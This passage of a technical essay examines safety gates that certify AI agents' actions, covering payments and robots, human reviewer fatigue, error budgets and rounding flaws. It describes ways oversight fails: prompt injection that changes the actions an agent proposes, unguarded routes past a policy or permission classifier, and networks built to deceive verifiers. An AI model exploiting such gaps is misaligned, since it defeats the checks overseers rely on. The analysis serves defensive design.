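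- If the reviewer approves without settling the source, no certificate covers the payment. Human approval is then a judgement outside the certificate. The program can still check the balance, the payee and the amount, but it cannot prove that the payment satisfies the safety rule.

The log should distinguish these two kinds of approval from each other and from actions the gate allowed by itself. Otherwise an auditor who finds an unsafe payment cannot tell whether the proof or the person was wrong.

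There also needs to be a rule for requests that nobody answers. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, a draft standard for work shared between people and agents, record escalation and a deliberate refusal to decide as explicit events, so that nobody can confuse them with a timeout or a crash. A payment gate should treat an expired request as refused, and it needs someone to send the request to. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Assured Autonomy*, argue that designers should extend a system's autonomy only when each safety signal has a response specified in advance and a named person responsible for escalation.

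### When the system cannot wait

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, set out what a robot should do when none of its candidate movements passes the safety check. Their fallback ladder has four steps:

1. Stop, using a braking manoeuvre that engineers have already verified.
2. Recover, by reversing to the most recent position from which the robot had an admissible movement.
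3. Replan, with more candidates, more variety among them and a shorter planning horizon.
4. Escalate, by asking a person to take over the controls, and save the recorded observations for later analysis.

As defined, the ladder runs until one step succeeds. Read literally, it would always end at step 1, because the robot can always stop. The sensible reading is that the robot stops first, then tries the other steps to get moving again.

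The first step must be proved in advance because the robot may have only a fraction of a second to act. Engineers verify the braking manoeuvre offline for every state in the robot's operating range. The proof depends on a cautious model of the robot and reliable sensor readings of the free space around it. An unexpected load can invalidate the proof. A robot moving at one metre per second and decelerating at 2 m/s² stops in 25 centimetres, but it needs 50 if a heavy load halves its deceleration. The verified range therefore has to include the heaviest load the robot may carry.

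Zhong and colleagues also require developers to report how often the robot reaches each step, because a robot that stops constantly does no useful work.

A designer can also attach a fallback to every approval. In *Certify, Then Select*, Moroncelli and Roveda (2026) certify each short sequence of robot movements together with a backup that then holds position or brakes. If no sequence can be certified at the next decision, the robot already has a proven way to stop. For stationary obstacles, the guarantee holds as long as the robot moves as predicted. For moving obstacles, it also depends on the forecast of their movement and covers only the planned length of the backup.

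A certified movement can still leave the robot in a safe position with no certified way forward. The controller draws eight candidates at each decision. All eight fail certification about 6 per cent of the time if 30 per cent of the robot's possible movements are certifiable, and 66 per cent of the time if only 5 per cent are. Moroncelli and Roveda therefore make the controller favour movements that are likely to keep certified candidates available. In simulations of a simple wheeled robot with one of its usual routes blocked, this raised the success rate from 81 to 99 per cent.

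Payments can have fallbacks too. For instance, a shop might reserve the money without transferring it, which keeps the sale open and is easy to reverse. The gate has to certify the reservation as a separate action, under its own rule.

### Fixed rules and learned routing

The steps for choosing an outcome are fixed rules. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simpler set for software agents. Deny rules come first and override all others, allow rules then approve low-risk actions, and everything else goes to a person. The rules sort actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. Anyone can read and test such rules, but coarse categories group different actions together. For example, deleting a scratch file and deleting a customer's records may both count as "delete". Finer categories avoid this but take more work to maintain.

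In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to decide, for each proposed action, whether to execute it, ask the user or refuse. The model reads the user's task, the earlier steps, the proposed action and sometimes a note about the user's preferences.

The researchers collected 9,203 examples, partly from agents working in real business applications, such as ticketing and health records, and partly from public test sets. Two language models labelled each example. The researchers then settled the disagreements and checked all 1,436 test examples. They report 92 per cent human agreement on those labels, so an accuracy much above that would mean little.

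The model gives each decision a probability, p(execute), p(ask) and p(refuse), and the program applies a threshold τ:

1. Refuse if p(refuse) is at least as large as each of the others.
2. Otherwise, execute if p(execute) / (p(execute) + p(ask)) ≥ τ.
3. Otherwise, ask.

With probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, the ratio is about 0.67, so the system executes the action at τ = 0.65 and asks at τ = 0.68. An operator can therefore make the system more cautious by raising τ, without retraining it, and changing τ never overrides a refusal. The best balance between the two kinds of routing error came at τ = 0.78 for a password manager and τ = 0.38 for a ticketing system.

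Chen and colleagues kept an email service out of the training data to see how well the model would cope with something new:

| Measure | Familiar services | New email service |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 91.0% | 85.4% |
| Harmful actions refused | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Asked when it should have executed | 5.1% | 16.5% |
| Executed when it should have asked | 5.0% | 7.7% |

The best general-purpose model in the comparison, Claude Opus 4.7, decided 72.7 per cent of cases correctly on the familiar services and 80.8 per cent on email. It had no training on this labelling scheme, so the comparison favours Safety Sentry. The first column also uses τ = 0.68, which the researchers chose on the test set, although a value chosen beforehand gave similar results. When they varied the agent that proposed the actions, the share of wrongly executed actions in the last row ranged from 5.5 to 14.7 per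 cent.

The 5.0 per cent in the first column means that about 24 of 488 actions ran when the user should have had a say. A certifying gate can't allow such errors, but it can still use a learned router if the router handles only actions that have failed certification. The router would choose between refusing, testing again and asking, and could not execute anything. A mistake might waste a reviewer's time or turn away a good customer, but it could lead to an unsafe payment only if a reviewer approved it. Similarly, in Zhong and colleagues' robots, a learned model ranks the possible movements and a fixed check decides which ones the robot may make.

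### What the reviewer should receive

Approval requests often leave out what the person needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports fall into both groups. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

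A certifying gate can do better because its calculation already contains the explanation. For the payment at 0.46, the reviewer should receive:

- the failing branch: the score may come from a sanctions screen;
- the violated constraint: the score could be as high as 0.56, and the limit for that source is 0.52;
- the fact that would settle it: if the source is a credit check, the payment passes. A new reading of 0.46 that is accurate to within 0.06 would also be enough.

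The program should take these items from the certificate, not ask a language model to write a plausible reason afterwards. In *Why Not?*, Khan (2026) compares the two approaches for satellite schedules, where an operator may want to know why the scheduler rejected an image request. Khan's program forces the request into the schedule, which makes the problem impossible to solve, and then removes the constraints one at a time. It discards a constraint if the problem is still impossible without it, and puts it back if the problem becomes solvable. The remaining constraints together rule out the request, and every one of them is necessary.

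Each constraint has a label that operators understand, such as "storage" or "deadline". The program also looks for the smallest change that would make room for the request, then solves the whole schedule again to confirm that the change works. In Khan's test, all 15 cited constraints and all 7 proposed changes were correct. An explanation layer separate from the scheduler gave a false cause in 29 per cent of cases and an incomplete answer whenever a rejection had several causes. The test used only one small schedule, so the percentages are rough.

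Incomplete answers also matter for a gate. In the earlier server example, the load score was 3.8 and the limits were 5.0 for test servers, 4.5 for internal ones and 4.2 for live ones. With ε = 0.15, the worst score is 4.55, so the internal and live branches fail. If the request mentions only the live branch, the reviewer may confirm that the server is not live, and the gate will refuse again because the server could still be internal. Confirming that it is a test server would rule out both failing branches. The program should list every failing branch or ask for one fact that rules them all out.

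The reviewer also needs to know what counts as an answer. *LASER* (Tang and Zhu, 2026) describes a program that reads technical standards for internet protocols and decides whether the text supports a claim about how a protocol behaves. When it cannot decide, it returns a list of open questions. Some concern missing evidence. Others concern a later correction that might override the text, and these stay open until the program establishes whether the correction applies, even if it has searched and found no correction. Similarly, failing to find a sanctions record does not show that the score came from a credit check. The reviewer needs positive evidence, such as the credit agency's record of the request.

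When Tang and Zhu introduced errors into the program's sources, most of the errors only made the program abstain. It accepted a false claim only when they marked an unconfirmed correction as verified. Similarly, a payment gate would accept a false claim if a reviewer confirmed the wrong source.

### How well people review

The most direct recent measurement comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most approval requests in its programming agent with an automatic classifier. Users had been approving 97 per cent of requests to run a command. That figure alone proves little, because most commands are harmless, so Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. At one point in each session, the approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real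 one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) rejected it, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

The testers became less careful with practice. Early in a session they rejected about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they rejected only about 5 per cent. They were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people guarding their own money might do better. Anthropic's users rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent proposed, so they don't approve everything automatically. But people may reject a plan because they want something else, rather than because they noticed a danger.

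Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people in their ordinary work through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Between the first and last tenths of their reviews, the average number of comments fell by 22 per cent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. The typical time before a review arrived grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects a longer queue rather than closer reading.

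This pattern fits *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's proposals without checking them. It could also mean that the agents' code improved over those months. Yu and colleagues could not rule this out because they had no direct measure of code quality. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, which is some evidence against a general decline in standards.

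If attention runs out, referring more cases can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 agent actions, most of them chosen to be difficult. The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes for the first C reviews. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action drops by two percentage points with each review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent:

| Reviews before fatigue (C) | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if everything is referred |
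|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The simulation assumes that reviewers tire in this way, so it cannot show that they do. Turan also excludes areas such as bank fraud, where operators eventually learn the correct answers and can measure how well the reviewers perform.

### Reviewer hours at a 43 per cent referral rate

The exact test refused about 43 per cent of card transactions in the data that Delattre and colleagues used. At that rate, a company that handled 10,000 payments a day and referred every refusal to people would have 4,300 cases to review, which would take 143 hours at two minutes each. If a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, the company would need 24 reviewers, each deciding about 180 cases. They would reach their fiftieth case after 100 minutes, and in Anthropic's experiment people who had seen that many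 requests caught very little. Limiting each reviewer to 50 cases a day would take 86 people.

Automatic retests save more work than faster reviewing does. If lookups settle 80 per cent of the refusals, 860 cases remain. Five people could handle these in the available hours, but with the limit of 50 cases each, 18 people would be needed.

Referral can also undo much of the gate's protection. Suppose 1 per cent of the 4,300 refused payments, or 43, are unsafe. If reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of them, the same share as Anthropic's testers caught, they would approve about 37. Refusing all 4,300 would let none through but would also turn away 4,257 good payments. Payment reviewers may well do better than the testers, because they see requests that name the failing branch and the deciding fact, while the testers saw commands without that information. An operator should test how many unsafe payments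 reviewers catch before relying on them.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers change or reject a proposal. It also recommends planting incorrect proposals among the real ones and blocking them before they take effect. If reviewers approve the incorrect proposals, the system is more autonomous in practice than its written policy describes.

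The operator can use the share of planted errors that reviewers catch to help choose between referral and refusal. Suppose, as before, that a review costs 5 euros, a wrong approval costs 500, and 1 per cent of referred payments are unsafe. If reviewers catch 13.6 per cent of the unsafe payments and approve everything else, each referral costs 5 euros for the review and about 4.30 for the expected mistakes. Referral is then worthwhile if a good payment earns the company more than about 9.40 euros. If a wrong approval costs 50,000 euros, a good payment has to earn about 440, so the company would do better to refuse most of these payments than to refer them.

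## What the guarantee depends on

A certificate guarantees a safe payment only if the true record lies in the neighbourhood of the observed one, the safety rule has the right limits, and the program computes what the proof describes. The proof does not establish any of these conditions, so the operator has to ensure they hold in other ways.

### Measuring the budget

Delattre and colleagues measured their budget by damaging records on purpose. They introduced one fault at a time into the adapters that pass tool results to the agent, generated 4,000 records per fault, and compared each damaged record with the correct one:

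| Fault | Wrong labels | Records within d = 1 and ε = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong source, policy version or environment | one | 100% |
| Small random errors in the numbers | none | 99.8% |
| Inconsistent rescaling | none | 97.4% |
| Old value from a cache | none | about 64% |
| Numbers in the wrong fields | none | about 13–18% |
| Numbers from another record | none | at most about 1% |

The certificate gives little protection if the separate checks on the record's format, identity and age miss the faults at the bottom of the table. When the numbers came from another record, 32.5 per cent of the actions that the gate allowed in finance were unsafe, as were 24.4 per cent in server monitoring. With old cached values, the figures were 1.4 and 1.8 per cent.

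Some faults that the budget is meant to cover still exceed it, because ε covers only 95 per cent of their numerical errors. On a rule with six numbers, the rate of unsafe approvals with a budget chosen this way was about 3.8 per cent, whether the budget was a ball, a box or an ellipsoid.

Delattre and colleagues also tested their list of branches by removing the entries for one fault at a time and checking whether the true label was still on the list. It always was for all three label faults. This can happen only if other entries already included the same labels, so the test shows that the entries overlap, but not that the list would cover a fault nobody had thought of.

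A budget measured on one system may not suit another. When the researchers passed the same faults through an adapter into Marble, the fraud engine, 95 per cent of the relevant numerical errors were below 0.052, compared with 0.079 to 0.095 in the main experiment. They set ε to 0.052 using half the data and tested it on the other half. Among faults the budget was meant to cover, the error exceeded the budget and changed Marble's decision in 0.6 per cent of cases. Among the remaining faults, this happened in 20.7 per cent of cases.

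### When the error is larger

Faults can also occur together. Two label faults produced two wrong labels, and three produced three. In the simulation, two labels were wrong about 5 per cent of the time when the faults occurred independently, and every time when an attacker triggered both. Delattre and colleagues recommend d = 2 if an attacker can cause faults. Pairs of numerical faults were worse, with 95th-percentile errors of about 0.8 and 1.1, roughly ten times ε.

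A wrong label combined with an old cached number usually stayed within the budget, but without a joint certificate the combination could still do harm. In finance, it made 13.6 per cent of the joint-gap witnesses unsafe.

To find out where the guarantee ends, the researchers kept the certificate for d = 1 and ε = 0.10 while letting an attacker choose the worst record from a larger neighbourhood:

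| Largest error available to the attacker | Unsafe approvals, finance | Unsafe approvals, server monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong label, numbers off by 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong label, numbers off by 0.11 | 4.6% | 8.3% |
| One wrong label, numbers off by 0.50 | 98% | 99.8% |
| Two wrong labels, numbers off by 0.10 | 12.6% | 29.7% |

The guarantee ends as soon as an error exceeds the budget, because the exact test uses all of it. The test allows an observed risk score of 0.42 because an error of 0.10 would make the true score 0.52, which is still within the sanctions screen limit. An error of 0.11 would make the true score 0.53, which is over the limit. Random errors would do less damage, because these figures come from an attacker who always chose the worst error.

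A fabricated record can be much further from the truth and still pass the gate. The gate allowed 28 per cent of fabricated records at a distance of 0.40 and all of them at about 0.68. Proving the safety rule more carefully would not help, because the gate has no access to the true record.

### Old data

A score can be correct when a program stores it and wrong when the gate uses it. Delattre and colleagues measured this drift with card data, comparing records from the same card at different times:

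| Age of the record | 60 seconds | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th-percentile drift | 0.174 | 0.239 | 0.292 | 0.306 |
| Unsafe approvals, judged by the current record | 1.8% | 3.4% | 5.8% | 7.1% |
| False allows, judged by the old record's neighbourhood | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are compatible because they use different standards. Suppose a cache returns a sanctions screen score of 0.40, and the gate proves that every score from 0.30 to 0.50 is safe and allows the payment. If the current score is 0.57, the payment is unsafe, but the proof is still correct. The approval does not count as a false allow, because 0.57 lies outside the neighbourhood.

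Unsafe approvals can't be more common than records that have left the neighbourhood. In practice they are rarer, because some scores move in the safe direction and others stay well below the limit. After 60 seconds, more than 5 per cent of records had drifted further than 0.10, but only 1.8 per cent of decisions led to unsafe approvals.

A second experiment covered ages from 1 to 120 seconds. The 95th-percentile drift passed 0.10 after about 10 seconds, but this estimate is uncertain because few cards had records so close together. Between 30 and 90 seconds, where there were more data, the drift was 0.13 to 0.17 and unsafe approvals made up 3 to 5 per cent. The table lists 1.8 per cent at 60 seconds, and Delattre and colleagues do not explain the difference.

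They found no age limit below one minute that had enough data and kept unsafe approvals under 1 per cent, so they recommend recalculating the score for each decision. An operator who must use older scores could declare a larger ε instead. For scores that are a minute old, ε = 0.174 would lower the cut-off for the payment from 0.42 to 0.346, and one score in twenty would still drift by more than ε. These numbers apply to card records, and a customer's credit score might change much more slowly.

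### Trusted components and other routes

The gate reads a record that another program, the *constructor*, assembles from the tools' outputs. The constructor and the checks on the record's format, origin and age belong to the *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold.

Delattre and colleagues simulated a faulty constructor that sometimes changed a label. As the probability of a change rose from 5 to 40 per cent, the rate of unsafe approvals rose from 0.25 to 1.7 per cent. The gate in this test treated the label it received as correct. A certifying gate would also test the other admissible labels, so it could tolerate a single changed label. But a corrupted constructor could change several labels at once, or replace a score of 0.46 with 0.20, and the gate would then certify the wrong record.

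Tools also return free text, which an attacker may have written. In one experiment, malicious text raised the rate of unsafe actions from 18.7 to 33.3 per cent without a gate, but had no effect on gates that read only the record and the proposed action. This protection would disappear if the constructor used a language model to extract the risk score from the text, because the attacker could then influence the record.

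The text can still change which action the agent proposes. A certificate shows that an action satisfies the safety rule, but not that the user wanted it. When an attack made the agent choose a tool for a different kind of action, 31 per cent of actions were still unsafe.

The gate must also control every route to the action, a requirement known as *complete mediation*. In Kubernetes, for example, a user can set the number of copies of a program when creating it, or change that number later with a separate scaling command. In the test by Delattre and colleagues, the Kyverno policy covered creation but not scaling, so an unsafe request could get through as a scaling command. The certifying gate blocked the request on both routes because the researchers had placed it on both. They also cite a stress test by Ji and colleagues, in which Claude Code's permission classifier examined a command but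 not some file edits that could have the same effect.

For payments, the simplest solution is to give the bank credentials only to the gate. The agent then cannot pay through another tool, even if it finds one.

### A correct proof of the wrong rule

Suppose someone enters the sanctions screen limit as 0.56 instead of 0.52. For the payment at 0.46, the highest possible score is 0.56, so both branches pass and the gate allows the payment. The proof is correct for the rule as written, but the payment's score could still exceed the intended limit of 0.52.

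Comparing two programs would not reveal the mistake. In the 200,000 comparisons between CAGE-Exact and Open Policy Agent, both programs used the same limits, so their results would have matched even if a limit had been wrong. A better check is to compare the rule with a separate statement of what it must achieve, as the team that encoded the medical guidelines did.

A payment company could similarly require that the sanctions screen limit never exceed the credit check limit. This would catch an entry of 0.62 but not one of 0.56. To catch the smaller mistake, someone has to compare the number with its source document. That is possible for the French housing rule, which transcribes a government order of 11 December 2023.

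A rule can also be incomplete or outdated. For example, a limit on the risk score does not stop the system from paying the same invoice twice. When a policy changes, the gate tests both the old and the new limits if the record includes the policy version and the list of branches contains both versions. If the new version is missing from the list, the gate may keep proving payments safe under limits that no longer apply. Audits can expose such mistakes if they check what happened to the payments instead of applying the same rule again.

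### Rounding in the gate

The proofs use exact numbers, but computers usually keep a fixed number of binary digits and round off the rest. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 gives slightly more than 0.3. With ε = 0.1 and a limit of 0.3, a gate would therefore refuse a score of 0.2, which should just pass. Rounding in the other direction could make the gate allow a case it should refuse.

A simple written rule can avoid this problem by storing scores as whole hundredths, because the comparison 42 + 10 ≤ 52 is then exact. If the test needs a square root, as computing the length ‖w‖ often does, the program can round the worst value up.

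Neural networks are harder to protect because they add many rounded numbers, and the order of addition affects the result. In double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. The order can depend on the hardware, the software and how many inputs the program processes together. *No Soundness in the Real World* describes specially built networks that classified about 98 per cent of test images correctly in one environment and 0.1 per cent in another. Every verifier in the study missed the hidden behaviour in at least some of them.

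Errors of this kind also affect the Lipschitz test. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a certifier that calculates in exact arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier still issued false certificates, because the networks themselves rounded their results. For three normally trained image classifiers, the false certificates covered only tiny changes, between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual values of ε, a search found no other images that would refute the certificates.

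Murray then altered the networks so that large intermediate values cancelled out at the end. In exact arithmetic this made almost no difference, but it greatly increased the rounding errors. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual ε, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. For the other two classifiers, it refuted 2.5 and 7.9 per cent of the certificates.

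The repair adds a margin for rounding. For a payment gate, let h be the exact score and ĥ the computed one. Suppose the two differ by at most E₀ at the observed numbers x, and by at most E₁ at any numbers x′ within ε of x. Then, in each branch:

1. Rounding at x′ gives ĥ(x′) ≥ h(x′) − E₁.
2. The Lipschitz property gives h(x′) ≥ h(x) − Lε.
3. Rounding at x gives h(x) ≥ ĥ(x) − E₀.

Together, these give ĥ(x′) ≥ ĥ(x) − Lε − E₀ − E₁. The gate should therefore require

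ĥ(x) > Lε + E₀ + E₁.

With L = 1, ε = 0.10 and rounding errors of at most 0.001, the score must exceed 0.102 instead of 0.10. Increasing L cannot replace this extra margin, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount no matter how close two inputs are. The program must also round L up, because a value even slightly below the true constant would make the test unsound.

Murray calculates the rounding bounds layer by layer, after first checking that no number becomes too large for the computer to represent. The bounds hold for any order of addition, although the machine-checked version of the proof covers only one order. The method takes milliseconds per input and loses few certificates on most of the networks tested. It loses more on the CIFAR-10 photographs, but comparing the network with a higher-precision run recovers most of the lost certificates. The proof does not cover the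 Python program that carries out the test, so the guarantee also depends on that program being correct.

### Rounding in randomised smoothing

The proof behind randomised smoothing assumes that noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover mostly the same values. This assumption can fail on a computer, because adding noise to a number can leave a trace of the original in the last digits, which a classifier can detect.

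Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a classifier for which randomized smoothing produces a wrong certificate even with a large sample. The classifier assigned the same class to almost all of 100,000 noisy copies of an input of about 0.82, so smoothing certified that class for all inputs within 1.26 of it. That range includes 0, but only 46 per cent of the noisy copies of 0 received that class, so the smoothed classifier gave the opposite answer there.

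The construction also extends to 1,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Smoothing certified every photograph for changes of up to 3, although each had a counterexample within a distance of 1. A supplier could use such a classifier to obtain impressive certificates on a known test set.

Voráček and Hein also provide a sound version of smoothing. On the ordinary classifiers they tested, its certificates were very similar to the usual ones, so the flaw matters most when someone has an incentive to exploit it. But when the inputs have a fixed set of possible values, as image pixels do, the sound version takes almost no extra time, so there is little reason to keep the unsound one.

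### Making the proof match the deployed program

An operator can also remove the uncertainty about how the deployed program rounds. If the program always uses the same precision and order of addition, a verifier can follow the same steps. *TAO* (2025) notes that software libraries with reproducible results exist, but that they run more slowly and take engineering work. Fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, is another option because its rounding errors have known limits. Jia and Rinard's method avoids the problem for networks with few possible inputs by running the deployed program on every one.

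### From one decision to many

A certificate covers one decision. Suppose a company limits each transfer to 5,000 euros and the daily total to 10,000, but the gate checks only the first limit. It will correctly certify four transfers of 3,000 euros each in one day, although they total 12,000.

The designer can prevent this by adding the day's running total to the record and requiring that

total so far + new transfer ≤ 10,000.

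The first three transfers bring the total to 3,000, 6,000 and 9,000 euros. The fourth would bring it to 12,000, so the gate refuses it. The same approach works for any condition that the gate can check on the state an action would produce. If the condition holds at the start and every allowed action preserves it, it holds after any number of actions, as long as nothing outside the gate changes the state.

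The program must check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, if two transfers of 3,000 euros arrive together when the total is 6,000, each would appear to bring it to 9,000, and the gate would allow both.

Errors in the recorded amounts can also add up. Suppose each amount may be wrong by 50 euros. After three transfers recorded at 3,000 euros each, the recorded total is 9,000 euros, but the true total could be 9,150. A fourth transfer recorded at 900 euros could be 950, bringing the day's true total to 10,100. A gate that allows for only one error of 50 euros would calculate a worst case of 9,950 and approve the transfer. The operator needs either exact amounts from the bank's ledger or a margin that grows with each transfer.

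A single number does not always contain enough of the history. An agent might give a contractor access to an empty folder and later move a confidential file into it. A rule could pass both actions if it checked only the folder's contents for the first and the file's owner for the second. To prevent the leak, the record for the second action must include everyone who can open the folder. Delattre and colleagues do not certify such sequences and leave them to future work. Until a method exists, the designer has to work out which earlier actions can affect the safety of the next one and include their effects in the record.
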